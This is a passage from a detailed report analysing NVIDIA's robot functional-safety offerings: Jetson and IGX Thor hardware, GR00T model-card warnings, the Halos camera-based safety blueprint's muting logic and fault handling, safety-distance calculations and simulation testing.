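So at least some of the island's circuits are present and active on Jetson Thor, but NVIDIA does not expect customers to control them. An exchange about DRIVE AGX Thor, the car computer, is weak evidence for the same conclusion, because Jetson has different software. In *Does Drive AGX Thor supports user-programmable R-Cores*, arqam.gadit asked about processors of the kind used in the island. NVIDIA's representative believed that the developer kit had none open to users and promised to check.

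NVIDIA was clearer about earlier Jetson modules. It once sold a safety package for an industrial Jetson module two generations older than Thor. *Jetson Safety Extension* describes the package, which included error reporting, a safety manual and a failure analysis. A notice at the top now marks it as discontinued and directs customers to IGX. For Jetson AGX Orin, the generation in between, NVIDIA said in the 2023 forum thread *Function Safety* that its commercial modules "are not enabled with functional safety elements".

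A firm using Jetson Thor should plan as though the module had no safety island. It is unclear whether NVIDIA has locked the island on these modules or only left it undocumented. The difference matters little in practice, because a developer who got programs running on the island would still lack NVIDIA's support for using them in a safety function.

### What the GR00T model cards tell users

A model card is a short document, published with an AI model, that describes the model's training, testing and limits. GR00T's model card is where a developer is most likely to come across a warning.

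The plainest warning is in a copy of the model card for GR00T N1, the first version, which NVIDIA released in March 2025. NVIDIA (2025) describes the model as "not tested or intended for use in mission critical applications" that require functional safety. Anyone who uses it in such applications does so at their "own risk and sole responsibility" and must add any guardrails it needs.

The copy is on the website of another company, AlphaNeural. Its release dates contain unfilled placeholders, so it may come from a draft. But a copy of the N1.7 card also has leftover instructions and a field marked for internal use, which suggests that NVIDIA's cards sometimes circulate in this state. The warning is probably NVIDIA's, but the copy alone doesn't prove that it appeared in the official N1 release.

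NVIDIA released GR00T N1.7 in April 2026. In a copy of the model card that someone reposted on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, NVIDIA does not mention functional safety. It makes users responsible for "safe integration of this model" before deployment, including guardrails and other safety mechanisms.

A third card, from NVIDIA's own account, covers a version of N1.7 released in July and trained further so that a Unitree G1 humanoid could pick up apples and put them on a plate (NVIDIA, 2026). The card's main text has neither the functional safety warning nor the sentence on guardrails. NVIDIA evaluated the model on a physical robot, but the card gives no success rate or number of trials.

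| Card | Licence | On functional safety | On guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|
| N1, March 2025 (copy) | NVIDIA License | "Not tested or intended" for it | User must add what is needed |
| N1.7, April 2026 (copy) | NVIDIA Open Model License | No statement | User must add them before deployment |
| N1.7 for apples, July 2026 | NVIDIA Open Model Agreement | No statement | No statement |

N1.5 and N1.6 came between N1 and N1.7, so NVIDIA could have dropped the warning with any of the three releases after N1. It may instead have moved the warning elsewhere. All three cards refer readers to separate "subcards", including one on safety and security, which could contain further conditions.

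The N1.7 wording is broader than the N1 sentence but in some ways weaker. It covers every deployment, while the N1 sentence concerned only applications that need functional safety. But developers could learn from the N1 sentence that NVIDIA had not tested the model for such uses. Under the N1.7 wording, they have a duty but must work out for themselves how much it requires. Someone with no safety background could take "guardrails" to mean a filter on the robot's spoken instructions.

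Both N1.7 cards contain one piece of engineering advice, which is to test according to the "V-model". Engineers first write requirements for the whole machine, then for each part, and design the parts to meet them. They then test each part, and finally the whole machine, against those requirements. The advice is sound and standard in functional safety, but it is hard to follow for developers who start with a downloaded model, because they have a finished part before they have written any requirements.

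### "Factory-floor ready" and early access

NVIDIA's announcement of N1.7 is more positive in tone than the cards. In the 17 April post, NVIDIA (2026) calls the model "factory-floor ready" for material handling, packaging and inspection, but it also labels the release "Early Access" in the opening sentence.

Both descriptions can be true, because NVIDIA bases the first on the licence. The announcement explains "factory-floor ready" by saying that commercial licensing allows production deployments "today". *EARLY ACCESS*, a notice on NVIDIA's developer forum, says more exactly that firms that had been using GR00T for research or prototypes no longer face a "licensing barrier" to deployment. Permission to use a model in a factory is useful, but it is not evidence that a robot running the model is safe to work near.

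The technical results in the announcement are about the model's ability to perform tasks. NVIDIA reports that increasing the training video of people at work from 1,000 to 20,000 hours more than doubled the model's average task completion rate, and that it validated the model on three robots. A higher completion rate does not necessarily mean that a robot is better at avoiding a colleague's hand.

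NVIDIA's July card for the apple model links to N1.7 without an early-access label. The early-access period may have ended, but the change could equally be an editing choice. In November 2026, NVIDIA's *Robotics Safety* still offered Halos Core to registered developers as early-access software, though the same page promised partners a "production-ready software stack". A firm that combined the two products in the summer of 2026 could have been building on a robot model and a safety operating system that were both unfinished.

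### Who can read the safety guidance

NVIDIA has written a good deal of safety guidance for robot makers, but how much of it a firm can read depends on the firm's relationship with NVIDIA.

| Guidance | Who can read it |
|---|---|
| GR00T cards, Jetson Thor technical brief, IGX safety brief | Anyone |
| IGX user guide | Anyone |
| Code and instructions for the camera-based safety design | Anyone |
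| Detailed architecture documents for Halos Core | Developers who register with NVIDIA |
| Application note on using IGX Thor in safety-related systems | Firms that sign a non-disclosure agreement |
| Safety manual, failure analysis, TÜV Rheinland inspection report | NVIDIA lists them in its brief without giving access terms |
| Software and safety documents for the QNX version | Firms that NVIDIA approves and that buy QNX licences |

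The public material is strongest on operating the hardware. NVIDIA's *SMCU NFW*, for example, explains how to load firmware onto the safety microcontroller in the smaller IGX developer kit, including which USB port to use. It helps a developer get the chip working, but not decide what the chip should do when a humanoid loses a camera.

According to the June 2026 safety brief, NVIDIA's application note explains how to address IEC 61508, ISO 13849 and ISO/IEC TS 22440, an emerging specification for using AI in safety functions. The note also contains more examples of safety architectures than the brief does. The other standards that NVIDIA names cover farm machinery and aircraft electronics. NVIDIA does not name ISO 25785-1, the draft standard for robots that balance, but it presents its list as examples, so the note may still cover that standard.

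NVIDIA has a reasonable motive for keeping detailed safety documents confidential. They show how a chip can fail, which competitors and attackers would like to know. Most firms can easily sign a non-disclosure agreement, but confidentiality is still a problem for start-ups, which often choose a computer in their first months, before they know the safety documents exist.

The QNX version is harder to get. According to QNX, NVIDIA judges applicants by their intended use, deployment environment and "program readiness", and approved firms must buy QNX licences before they receive the hardware and software. This screening may keep unprepared firms from misusing the product, but it could also exclude small firms when early advice would help them most.

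Forums fill some of the gap. NVIDIA has a section for IGX safety questions, and a November 2026 thread on its developer forum is about programming the safety island and the microcontroller on IGX Thor. Developers of car systems get less help there. In *Programming on Safety Island*, johannes.gehring asked for a guide to the island on the DRIVE computers. NVIDIA answered that the forum did not support safety topics and recommended contacting a company representative, which a start-up with one developer kit may not have.

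### From a GR00T demonstration to a safety-rated robot

A hypothetical firm of twenty people has a 60 kg humanoid and a customer who wants it to move plastic crates in a warehouse. The firm's engineers know machine learning and motor control, but none has worked in functional safety. The table shows which work falls to NVIDIA and which to the firm.

| Stage | NVIDIA supplies | The firm must do |
|---|---|---|
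| Demonstration | Jetson Thor, GR00T, training code, simulation | Record examples, train the model, keep people away |
| Hazard analysis | General guidance | Identify who could get hurt, how, and how badly |
| Safety functions | Safety island, Halos Core, example architectures | Specify each function, its required level and its safe state |
| Hardware | IGX Thor module | Add a safety microcontroller, safety-rated sensors and motor drives |
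| Fall behaviour | A computer that can run the firm's program | Design and test every controlled stop |
| Validation | Simulation tools, fault-reporting software | Test the finished robot, and test again after changes |
| Certification | Inspection of how the firm integrated NVIDIA's parts | Obtain certification from an outside body |

Building a demonstration is the easy part. NVIDIA trained its apple model on 402 examples, which operators recorded by steering the robot with a headset. At a minute each, the examples would take less than seven hours to record. Our firm could buy a Jetson kit for $5,499, record a few hundred crate lifts and show the customer a working robot within weeks. That robot would have no safety function beyond any emergency stop the engineers had added, so people would have to stay out of its reach.

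Next, the firm has to analyze the hazards, starting again from the machine instead of the model. The robot could fall on a worker, trap a hand between a crate and a shelf, drop its load, or step backwards into someone. For each danger, the engineers estimate how bad the injury could be, how often people are exposed and whether they could get out of the way. NVIDIA cannot do this for them, because the answers depend on the robot's weight, the height of the shelves and the routes people walk. Some remedies need no electronics, such as lighter crates or a marked lane that workers do not enter.

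For the remaining dangers, the engineers define safety functions that can overrule GR00T. They should not count on the model to protect people, and its speed is one of the reasons. According to the N1.7 card, the model needs 93.8 milliseconds on Jetson Thor to turn one camera image into a batch of movements, even with NVIDIA's fastest software. If someone reaches in just after the camera has taken a picture, they first appear in the next one:

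wait for the next image: up to 93.8 ms

process that image: 93.8 ms

total: up to about 188 ms

A hand moving at two metres per second travels nearly 38 cm in that time, before the motors begin to slow it. The robot might also finish several movements from the old batch first, adding to the delay. This assumes that GR00T reacts to the person at all, which NVIDIA does not promise. A separate function could monitor the space around the arm, limit its speed whenever someone is close, and let GR00T control only how the arm lifts the crate.

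The firm now needs the safety island, so it replaces the Jetson module with an IGX one. The new module fits the old board, and the software versions match, so the crate-lifting program moves over seamlessly. But a board designed for Jetson Thor may well have no place for the safety microcontroller, in which case the firm must redesign or replace the board. NVIDIA also requires custom IGX designs to go through its certification programme, which tests software compatibility. Starting with the $7,000 IGX kit, which includes the microcontroller, would have cost about $1,500 more and might have avoided the redesign.

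The robot maker is still almost entirely responsible for how its robot falls. None of the parts NVIDIA listed at the Halos launch controls a fall, so the maker's engineers have to design a controlled stop for each type of fault, posture and load. The maker may find it harder to hire someone who has done this before than to buy the right computer.

Validation continues after the product ships. If the customer introduces a new crate, the firm will probably retrain GR00T, and the robot will move differently in ways nobody has specified. NVIDIA describes upgrading from N1.6 to N1.7 as a "drop-in swap", which is true of the software interface. For safety purposes, though, N1.7 is a new component, because NVIDIA replaced the part of the model that interprets images and language and trained it on far more video of people. The firm can keep much of its earlier evidence after a swap if the speed limit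 and protective stop work independently of GR00T, but it has to repeat the tests if its safety argument depends on how GR00T tends to behave.

NVIDIA argues that its inspected parts let customers concentrate their certification work on their own "application logic". This does save work, but a humanoid's application logic includes the protective functions and the controlled fall, the parts with the least established practice to copy.

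### Whether responsibility is shared

NVIDIA says in all three GR00T cards that trustworthy AI is "a shared responsibility". This is reasonable because the same model might run a small robot sorting apples in a laboratory or a 129 kg one in a warehouse, and only the robot's maker knows the load, the floor and who walks past. A promise from NVIDIA that GR00T was safe would also mean little once a customer had retrained it. Publishing the model openly lets independent researchers look for its failures too.

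In the copy of the N1 card, NVIDIA also uses the phrase "shared responsibility", but it assigns "sole responsibility" to anyone who uses the model in an application that needs functional safety. The two statements are compatible if NVIDIA's share consists of documentation, tools and general policies. But the firm using the model is then solely responsible where a mistake could injure someone.

This matters more because NVIDIA's help doesn't go to the firms that most need it. Anyone can download GR00T and order a Jetson kit, but these have the least safety support in NVIDIA's range. The safety island, the microcontroller and the safety manual come with IGX, and companies must sign an agreement to get the fullest guidance. Companies with experienced safety engineers will know to ask for all of this, but those without are more likely to start with the free model and the cheaper kit, and to learn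 what is missing when a customer asks for a safety certificate.

NVIDIA is open about the better route. It publishes the comparison between Jetson and IGX, releases the code for its camera-based design for free, and charges only modestly more for the IGX module. But beginners get no clear direction to IGX when they start. NVIDIA could add one sentence, about as long as the warning in the N1 copy, to every GR00T card and the first page of the Jetson Thor brief, stating that it offers functional safety support only on IGX.

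## How the published design for camera-based safety works

The Halos Outside-In Safety Blueprint, which anyone can read, is a reference design of working software and instructions that customers adapt to their own sites. Its cameras are fixed to the building. NVIDIA calls this outside-in safety, as opposed to inside-out safety, which relies on the robot's own sensors.

A camera on a warehouse wall can see a worker hidden from a forklift by a stack of pallets. NVIDIA also wants the design to "maximize operational throughput", which can conflict with safety. If the cameras can only slow or stop a machine, a person they miss is about as safe as without them. In NVIDIA's main example, however, the cameras also allow the system to switch off part of a forklift's own protection so that it can work faster, which makes missing a person much more dangerous.

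### From a camera image to a command

The blueprint needs perception software to analyze the camera video. The reference version uses a separate NVIDIA warehouse product. In that product, a neural network called RT-DETR finds people and vehicles in each image, and a tracker follows them. During set-up, an engineer draws zones ("regions of interest") and lines ("tripwires") on the camera views. When someone enters a zone or crosses a line, the software publishes a short message.

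A small program compares each message with a list of rules and converts it into a numbered safety event. In the trailer example in NVIDIA's *Integration Guide*, a person crossing the tripwire into the trailer becomes event 2. The rest of the system, which NVIDIA calls the Safety Core, bases its decisions on these events and does not detect people itself. Customers can therefore substitute other perception software that publishes messages in the same format, but the Safety Core cannot react to a person that software fails to detect.

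The Safety AI Monitor checks whether the cameras are fit to use. It first records each camera's normal range of brightness, contrast, sharpness, detail and colour over a set period, five minutes in NVIDIA's example, and then compares live images with that range. According to NVIDIA's *Safety AI Monitor (SAIM)*, the monitor can detect a blocked or fogged lens, lost focus, bad lighting, and a lost or corrupted video stream. It reports a camera as invalid only after a problem has lasted for a while, so that brief glitches don't cause constant alarms. At start-up, it treats every camera as invalid until it has received a run of good images.

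NVIDIA says the monitor also detects "out-of-distribution" images, which here means images whose measured characteristics fall outside the usual range for that camera. In machine learning, the term usually means images unlike those used to train a network. The definition used here is easier to check but leaves out much of what can confuse a network.

A newer component, the Perception Container Monitor, checks whether the perception software is running and producing plausible data.

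The Safety Event Integrator combines reports from several cameras. If two cameras see the same worker walk through a dock door, it should recognise one event instead of two. It scores how similar the reports are in time, place and attributes such as object type and speed. NVIDIA's *SEI Configuration* gives these scores default weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and two reports merge if their overall similarity is at least 0.4. The time score follows a bell curve with a width of 10 milliseconds, so it falls quickly. Suppose the place score is 0.8, the attributes match perfectly, and the integrator simply adds the weighted scores:

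reports 10 ms apart: 0.4 × 0.61 + 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.76

reports 30 ms apart: 0.4 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.52

Both pairs of reports merge under the default settings. NVIDIA also offers a stricter threshold of 0.75 for high precision, under which a gap of 30 milliseconds, about one video frame, would keep the reports separate.

The integrator appears to forward a report even if it matches no other, marking it "passthrough", so one camera's sighting of a person is enough. This is safer than requiring two cameras to agree, because a miss by either would then leave the person unreported. In the June launch article, NVIDIA described a stricter filter, in which events must "meet a high confidence threshold" before the integrator forwards them.

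The integrator also marks events more than one second old as stale, and the system ignores them. This prevents the system from acting on where a forklift used to be, but a late warning about a person also has no effect.

Next, the Safety Decision Maker turns events into commands. It is a finite state machine, a program that is always in one of a limited number of states and changes state only when defined events occur. Engineers can examine every one of its states, which they cannot do with a neural network. Customers can run the decision maker on IGX Thor's safety island, on the main processors, or on an ordinary server. If it runs on the island, the integrator and the program that creates the events still run on the main processors under Linux. The island protects the decision maker from a crash elsewhere on the chip, but it cannot recover events that never reach it.

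The Safety Black Box keeps a log that every component can write to. After an accident, investigators could use the log to see when the system switched off the forklift's protection and which events it had received. NVIDIA also plans a user interface but has not implemented it.

### Loading a trailer

To keep forklifts from treating cargo and trailer walls as obstacles, NVIDIA's design uses muting, which temporarily suspends a protective function under defined conditions. Factories have long muted light curtains, for instance for the few seconds a pallet needs to pass through.

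The decision maker tracks whether the forklift is in the trailer, how many people are in the trailer, and whether anyone is in a restricted area around its gate. Seven events can change its state.

| Event | Effect in the decision maker |
|---|---|
| Forklift crosses the tripwire into the trailer | Records the forklift as inside |
| Forklift crosses back out | Records the forklift as outside |
| Person crosses into the trailer | Adds one to the number of people inside |
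| Person crosses back out | Subtracts one |
| Person appears in the restricted area | Records the area as occupied |
| Restricted area clears | Records the area as empty |
| Safety software fails | Orders protection back on, reports an error and locks |

It orders muting only when the forklift is inside, the number of people is zero and the restricted area is empty:

| Forklift | People in trailer | Restricted area | Forklift's own protection |
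|---|---|---|---|
| Outside | Any number | Empty or occupied | Active |
| Inside | None | Empty | Muted |
| Inside | None | Occupied | Active |
| Inside | One or more | Empty or occupied | Active |
| Anywhere, after a serious fault | Any number | Empty or occupied | Active until someone releases the lock |

Suppose the forklift is stacking pallets in the trailer with its protection muted, and a worker steps into the restricted area. The perception software reports the worker, the integrator forwards the event, and the decision maker sends an "unmute" command. This switches the forklift's own sensors back on, and the forklift brakes only if they detect the worker close enough to require it. If the worker leaves the area without entering the trailer, the system mutes the protection again without anyone's approval.

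NVIDIA has given two accounts of what happens when a camera fails. In June, it wrote that a degraded camera causes the decision maker to reactivate the onboard protection until conditions recover. In the version 1.3 guides, the decision maker discards events from the failed camera and continues with the others. The *Deployment Guide* lists camera loss as a reason for the locked safe state only when all safety-relevant cameras are invalid.

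If steam covers one of three cameras, the forklift may therefore continue with its protection muted. This is reasonable if the other two cameras cover the whole area, but if only the blocked camera could see some corner, that corner is now unmonitored. A firm can program its decision maker to unmute the protection whenever any camera fails, because the system already sends each camera's status to every decision maker. But its engineers have to know that the reference version doesn't do this.

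A fault in the integrator, lost heartbeats, outdated decisions or a gap in the message sequence also triggers the locked safe state. The decision maker then keeps ordering the forklift's protection to stay on until a person types "release". It checks that the fault has gone, but NVIDIA warns that it "cannot see the work area", so the operator must first make sure that the trailer and the area around it are clear. On release, the decision maker resets its internal state, presumably including its count of people in the trailer, so anyone still inside would be missing from the count.

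The reference software can also bypass the operator. When the program that receives the commands restarts, it automatically requests a release, and the decision maker grants it if the fault has cleared. A firm adapting the code for a real dock would probably want to remove this automatic request.

NVIDIA describes the trailer example as "a safety concept inspected by TÜV Rheinland". A safety concept normally sets out the hazards, the functions that guard against them and how the system reaches a safe state, so the inspection presumably covered the reasoning behind muting and fallback. NVIDIA's announcement does not give the requirements TÜV Rheinland used, the version it examined or its findings. The locked safe state was added in a version published after the announcement. Inspecting a safety concept does not imply measuring how often the cameras miss people, or approving the released code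 or an installed dock.

### How large the restricted area has to be

The restricted area must be large enough for the forklift to stop before a worker who has just stepped over its edge can reach it. ISO 13855, the standard for positioning protective equipment, has a formula for this. In the 2024 edition it is:

S = K × T + D_DS + Z

S is the required distance and K is the person's speed, which the standard sets at 1.6 metres per second for walking. T is the total time from detection until the machine stops. D_DS allows for how far someone can reach past the point of detection, and Z covers other factors such as measurement error.

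The times below are assumptions for illustration, not measurements of NVIDIA's system.

| Step | Assumed time |
|---|---|
| Camera, network, detection and tracking | 0.5 s |
| Integrator, decision and command | 0.2 s |
| Forklift's protection restarts and detects the worker | 0.3 s |
| Braking | 1.0 s |
| Total | 2.0 s |

With a further assumed 1.2 metres for an outstretched arm and 0.3 metres for error in the camera's estimate of position, the distance is:

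S = 1.6 × 2.0 + 1.2 + 0.3 = 4.7 m

An extra half second of delay adds 0.8 metres, for a total of 5.5 metres. The default settings permit this delay because the integrator accepts events up to one second old, while the calculation assumed that they take half a second. NVIDIA suggests a window of one to five seconds when event delays vary. If an event could take five seconds, the distance would grow to 11.9 metres.

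The calculation so far covers only the worker's movement. A forklift approaching at two metres per second would travel two metres before it started to brake and about one more while braking, which raises the total to 7.7 metres. The extra half second then makes a difference of 1.8 metres, because the worker and the forklift are both moving. Dock doors are often about four metres apart, so a restricted area of this size would include the neighbouring doors. Workers there would keep reactivating the forklift's protection, and the site would lose some of the speed that muting was meant to provide.

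The distance also assumes that every program is running. The reference software detects a failed program or connection by counting missed heartbeats. With the default settings, detection takes far too long for any restricted area to make up for the delay.

| What has failed | Time for the heartbeat check to notice | Distance someone walks in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Connection between integrator and decision maker | About 20 s | 32 m |
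| Connection between decision maker and the forklift's command receiver | About 55 s | 87 m |
| Program that turns camera messages into events | About 250 s | 400 m |

Other checks may catch some of these faults sooner. Harm would also require a worker to approach during the gap while the protection is muted. But a forklift could drive into the trailer and back out in 250 seconds. NVIDIA tells customers who need faster detection to lower the limits. The command receiver is only a reference program standing in for a real machine. A production system would need a safety protocol with a short deadline, after which the forklift switches its own protection back on.

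### What muting does to a missed detection

Suppose the cameras miss one worker in 10,000 and the forklift's own sensors also miss one in 10,000. If both are active and their errors are unrelated, both miss the same worker once in 100 million cases. If the forklift's protection is muted, only the cameras are left, and they miss one worker in 10,000.

These numbers are invented, and they make the muted forklift no worse than one that has only its own sensors. In practice, the two kinds of sensor are unlikely to be equally good. Safety laser scanners are mature and have a known rate of dangerous failures. Muting replaces the scanner's detection with a neural network's, and the network's error rate varies from site to site. A system that can switch off a protective function needs to be about as reliable as that function.

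NVIDIA limits the risk by muting the forklift's protection only when the forklift is in the trailer and the cameras show nobody in the trailer or near the gate. People have little reason to be in a trailer during automated loading. NVIDIA can also argue that if a forklift keeps stopping, staff may be tempted to turn off its protection altogether, without cameras as a substitute.

The design handles perception errors mainly through the Safety AI Monitor and its fallback. This helps when a fault visibly affects the image, as with steam or a failed lamp. But it might not help if a worker in dark clothes crouches beside a pallet on a well-lit dock and the network mistakes the worker for cargo. The worker might fill 40 by 100 pixels of a 1,920 by 1,080 image, or about 0.2% of it, so the picture's overall brightness, contrast and colour would hardly change. The Safety AI Monitor would correctly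 report a healthy camera, and the Perception Container Monitor would find the software running normally, so neither would detect the mistake.

NVIDIA says the Safety AI Monitor keeps decisions from relying on "potentially degraded AI outputs", but this is true only of errors that come with a change in image quality. The monitor does not cover a network's mistakes on images that look normal, which are the errors that make muting most dangerous.

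A second camera at a different angle might see the crouching worker. This is the best protection the design offers, because one camera's report is enough. But both cameras feed the same network, so its mistakes can affect both. A light curtain across the dock door or a radar sensor would be a more independent check. NVIDIA's *Glossary* lists radar as a possible input, but the customer has to choose it, install it and show that it works.

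The reference design can also miscount people. For example, a worker walks through the restricted area towards the trailer, and the system correctly unmutes the forklift's protection. A pallet then blocks the camera's view as the worker crosses the tripwire, so the perception software misses the crossing. Because the restricted area is now empty and the system still counts zero people in the trailer, it mutes the protection with the worker inside.

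The trailer rule relies on a count of people entering and leaving, so an error persists until another event corrects it. If two people enter and the system counts one, the count falls to zero when the first person leaves, while the other is still inside. A crossing report that arrives too late, or comes from a camera the system no longer treats as reliable, also leaves the count wrong. If the software instead checked every image for people in the trailer, it would have another chance to find a missed worker a fraction of a second later.

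A lack of events from the perception software is also ambiguous. The dock may be empty, or messages may have stopped arriving or be in a format that the receiving program cannot read. NVIDIA says these message faults appear as "an absence of events rather than an error". Elsewhere in the same guide, it lists persistent loss of the message connection as a cause of a software failure alarm, so it's unclear how the system should behave. The integrator sends the decision maker a status message every five seconds, but this only proves that the connection between those two programs works.

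### Early access and a fault that can leave protection off

NVIDIA labels every version of the blueprint since 1.1 as early access. It warns in the notes for each one that some features are in an alpha state and "should not be used in production", but usually doesn't specify which features.

| Version | Main additions |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | Trailer loading, combining reports from several cameras, tests in simulation |
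| 1.2 | Decision maker on the safety island, Safety AI Monitor as a preview, an example with Agility's Digit |
| 1.2.1 | Published source code, newer perception software |
| 1.3 | Locked safe state, Perception Container Monitor as a preview, more image checks, tests with the safety software on real IGX Thor hardware |

Version 1.2.1 was the newest at the June launch. NVIDIA's *Index* (2026), last updated on 8 August, covers features from version 1.3, the latest in the release notes.

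When the Perception Container Monitor in version 1.3 finds a fault in the perception software, the decision maker treats that software as unreliable and logs incoming events without acting on them or ordering a safe state. If the forklift's protection is already muted at that point and a worker then walks in, the decision maker will record the event but not send the unmute command. As described, the protection would stay off until another fault triggered the lock or someone intervened.

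NVIDIA discloses the behaviour, says it has not validated it for safety use, and states that the monitor "must not be used to trigger a safe state". This makes some sense, because an unproven monitor could stop a warehouse with false alarms. But the launch script starts the monitor by default unless customers add an option to leave it out. Unmuting the forklift first and then ignoring the events would be safer.

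If someone enters zero for the time window in the settings file, the integrator logs a warning, replaces the value with five milliseconds and starts anyway. A mature safety product would normally refuse to start. With a five-millisecond window, almost every camera event would arrive too late and count as stale, including those about people.

The trailer application can handle only one forklift at a time. NVIDIA's *Known Limitations* warns that if several enter the area at once, the system may not reliably match commands to the right one. On a busy dock, it could mute the safety function on a forklift with people around it while the intended forklift keeps moving slowly.

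These faults are normal for early software, and NVIDIA publishes them in unusual detail. A robot maker with safety engineers can learn a lot from the code and fix the problems it finds. In *Deploy the Safety Core*, NVIDIA expects customers to extend or adapt the decision maker. But NVIDIA also supplies instructions that let an AI coding agent deploy the system from a single prompt, so a maker without safety engineers could get the demonstration running without knowing which of these behaviours to change.

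### "Open source" and the licence terms

At launch, NVIDIA described the blueprint as available "as open source". In the June release notes for version 1.2.1, it said the codebase "is now open source". Open-source software, in the usual sense, comes with a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it for any purpose.

NVIDIA has since rewritten the entry for version 1.2.1 to say that it publishes the source under its own licence terms, that the files have proprietary licence headers, and that publication "does not place the source under an open-source license". However, NVIDIA calls the blueprint "open source" on its undated robotics safety page.

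The licence terms also differ between parts. NVIDIA's *End-User License Agreement* places the blueprint's software under the NVIDIA Software and Model Evaluation License Agreement, whose title suggests trials more than commercial operation. The two neural networks have a separate open model licence. For the packaged software, NVIDIA's *Halos Outside-In Safety Framework* lists the NVIDIA Software License Agreement and product-specific terms. Customers must also sign up separately to get the firmware that runs the decision maker on the safety island.

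"Source-available" would be a more accurate label than "open source". Outsiders can read the code and check its muting logic, which is valuable in a safety product and still uncommon. But a start-up that relied on the "open source" label could build the code into its robot and only later learn that it needed NVIDIA's permission to sell the robot. It should ask NVIDIA in writing which licence applies before shipping anything.

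### From forklifts to humanoids

Some of the design should work well for humanoids. A camera on the wall can see past a large box that may block the view of the humanoid carrying it. The image checks, the log and the locked safe state don't depend on the type of machine. A room with one entrance where a humanoid works alone is much like the trailer, and cameras at the door could detect people before they get near the robot.

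NVIDIA includes a preview example for a shared space, in which cameras measure the distance between a person and Agility's Digit robot. The system slows the robot when the person is less than two metres away and triggers an emergency stop at less than one. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers the last metre in about 0.6 seconds. If an outstretched arm needs an allowance of 1.2 metres, as assumed earlier, one metre is too little even if the robot stops instantly. At that walking speed, two metres leaves half a second to detect the person and stop. These distances suit a demonstration, but a firm should not copy them into a product.

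NVIDIA describes the emergency stop as a command to "halt immediately". The trailer design only has to switch a forklift's own sensors back on. But a walking robot that halts mid-step may fall over, and here someone is less than a metre away. The system would need to react much earlier, and the robot would need a controlled way to stop. The blueprint does not provide one.

The Digit example also gets less protection from the Safety AI Monitor. The example requires the version of the perception software that merges several cameras into one overhead view, and that version's events do not record which camera they came from. NVIDIA notes that these events therefore stay trusted when a camera is blocked. The system locks if all the cameras fail, but if only one is blocked, it could miss a person in part of the room and still accept the merged view.

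Most jobs for humanoids also don't fit the trailer's basic rule, which gives the machine more freedom when nobody is near. A robot that hands tools to a worker always has someone near. It needs to track the worker's fingers relative to its gripper, but the blueprint measures the distance between a person and a robot as whole objects.

In the trailer, the forklift's final fallback is its own protection, which its maker has already built and tested. A humanoid from a firm with little safety practice may have no such protection to switch back on.

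## What simulation and synthetic testing can show

Testing the muted forklift with real workers in the trailer would endanger anyone the cameras missed. NVIDIA instead stages such cases in simulation, where a virtual worker can walk behind the forklift thousands of times. The results are useful for a real dock or humanoid only if the simulation behaves like the real thing and covers enough different situations.

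### The tools and their status

Isaac Sim renders what each camera would see and uses a physics engine to calculate how objects move and collide. One of the engines NVIDIA offers is Newton, an open-source project it developed with Google DeepMind and Disney Research. A physics engine advances the scene in small time steps. At each step, it calculates the forces, including those between touching objects, and updates every position and speed. If the friction value for a floor is wrong, the error in the simulated motion grows from step to step.

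Isaac Lab trains policies, the learned models that choose a robot's movements, by running many simulated robots at once. Isaac Lab-Arena tests finished policies. NVIDIA's paper *Isaac Lab* (2025) describes Arena as a framework that runs evaluations in parallel and initially scores them with fixed rules. Such a rule might check whether a box ended up on the shelf. A safety test needs other rules, such as a limit on hand speed whenever a person is within reach.

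Cosmos generates video, and its Transfer models can add rain, snow or smoke to an existing scene. *Cosmos 3 splits physics simulation from rendering* (O'Shei, 2026) describes two newer approaches. In Sim-Transfer, an ordinary physics engine calculates the contacts and Cosmos only produces the realistic image. Sim-Bimanual predicts the next images directly from a robot's 59 joint values, and in models of this kind small errors can build up until the image of a firm grip degrades into noise. Sim-Transfer is the safer choice for testing because engineers can check the physics separately from the image.

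NVIDIA said in its June 2026 technical article that its Halos Infra tools were available "but not yet for safety applications". It did not list the tools, but they presumably include simulation. NVIDIA does not appear to have announced a safety qualification for any of them since. According to *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026), the November release of Isaac Lab 3.0 and a new robot model, GR00T 2, concerned precision and scale in robot training.

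Qualification matters because a faulty test tool can hide a defect in the product. IEC 61508 therefore requires developers to justify their trust in such tools. A tool that helps build the product can also introduce defects, and Isaac Lab is close to being such a tool when a firm uses it to train a policy.

The *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*, which Topan, Anand and colleagues wrote for cars, requires engineers to measure a simulator's realism before they use its results as safety evidence. In one check, engineers replay a recorded drive in simulation with the same software and sensor data, and count any difference from the real drive as simulator error. A robot maker could do the same with a recording of a worker crossing a loading dock.

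### The closed-loop test

NVIDIA supplies a simulated version of the trailer example for testing the blueprint. It runs the same safety software as a real installation, but the warehouse is virtual.

| Step | What happens | Simulated or real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Isaac Sim moves the forklift and people, and renders camera streams at 30 images a second | Simulated |
| 2 | The perception software finds people and the forklift, and reports when they enter zones or cross lines | Real software |
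| 3 | The Safety Event Integrator combines reports from several cameras | Real software |
| 4 | The Safety Decision Maker chooses to mute or unmute | Real software |
| 5 | A communication program translates the command into protocols that industrial controllers use | Real software |
| 6 | An indicator light in the virtual warehouse changes | Simulated |

The safety decision returns to the simulation, closing the loop, but does not control the forklift. NVIDIA states in the version 1.3 release notes that the decision "does not change how the forklift drives", although its *Overview* of closed-loop testing still shows the decision setting the forklift's speed. If a virtual worker steps into the forklift's path, the light changes but the forklift keeps to its route. The test can therefore show that the command was correct and on time, but not that a machine stopped before reaching anyone, which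 is the hardest step for a humanoid.

Engineers can run the loop in two ways. In software-in-the-loop testing, the simulation and the safety software share one ordinary computer. This is quick to set up and suits everyday development. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, the perception and decision software run on a real IGX Thor, and the decision maker can run on the Thor's functional safety island. The images and commands also cross a real network. The test can therefore reveal delays or memory shortages that would not appear on a powerful workstation.

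The cameras, people and forklift are virtual even when the test uses the real computer, so NVIDIA's *Hardware-in-the-Loop Testing* says that a result validates the decision path, "not a vehicle's response to it".

NVIDIA estimates that a team can test more than 100 scenarios a day in simulation, compared with five to ten on physical equipment. Even if the real gain is smaller, a firm can rerun a whole set of tests after every software change, which few firms could do with real forklifts.

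### Scoring an alarm against the truth

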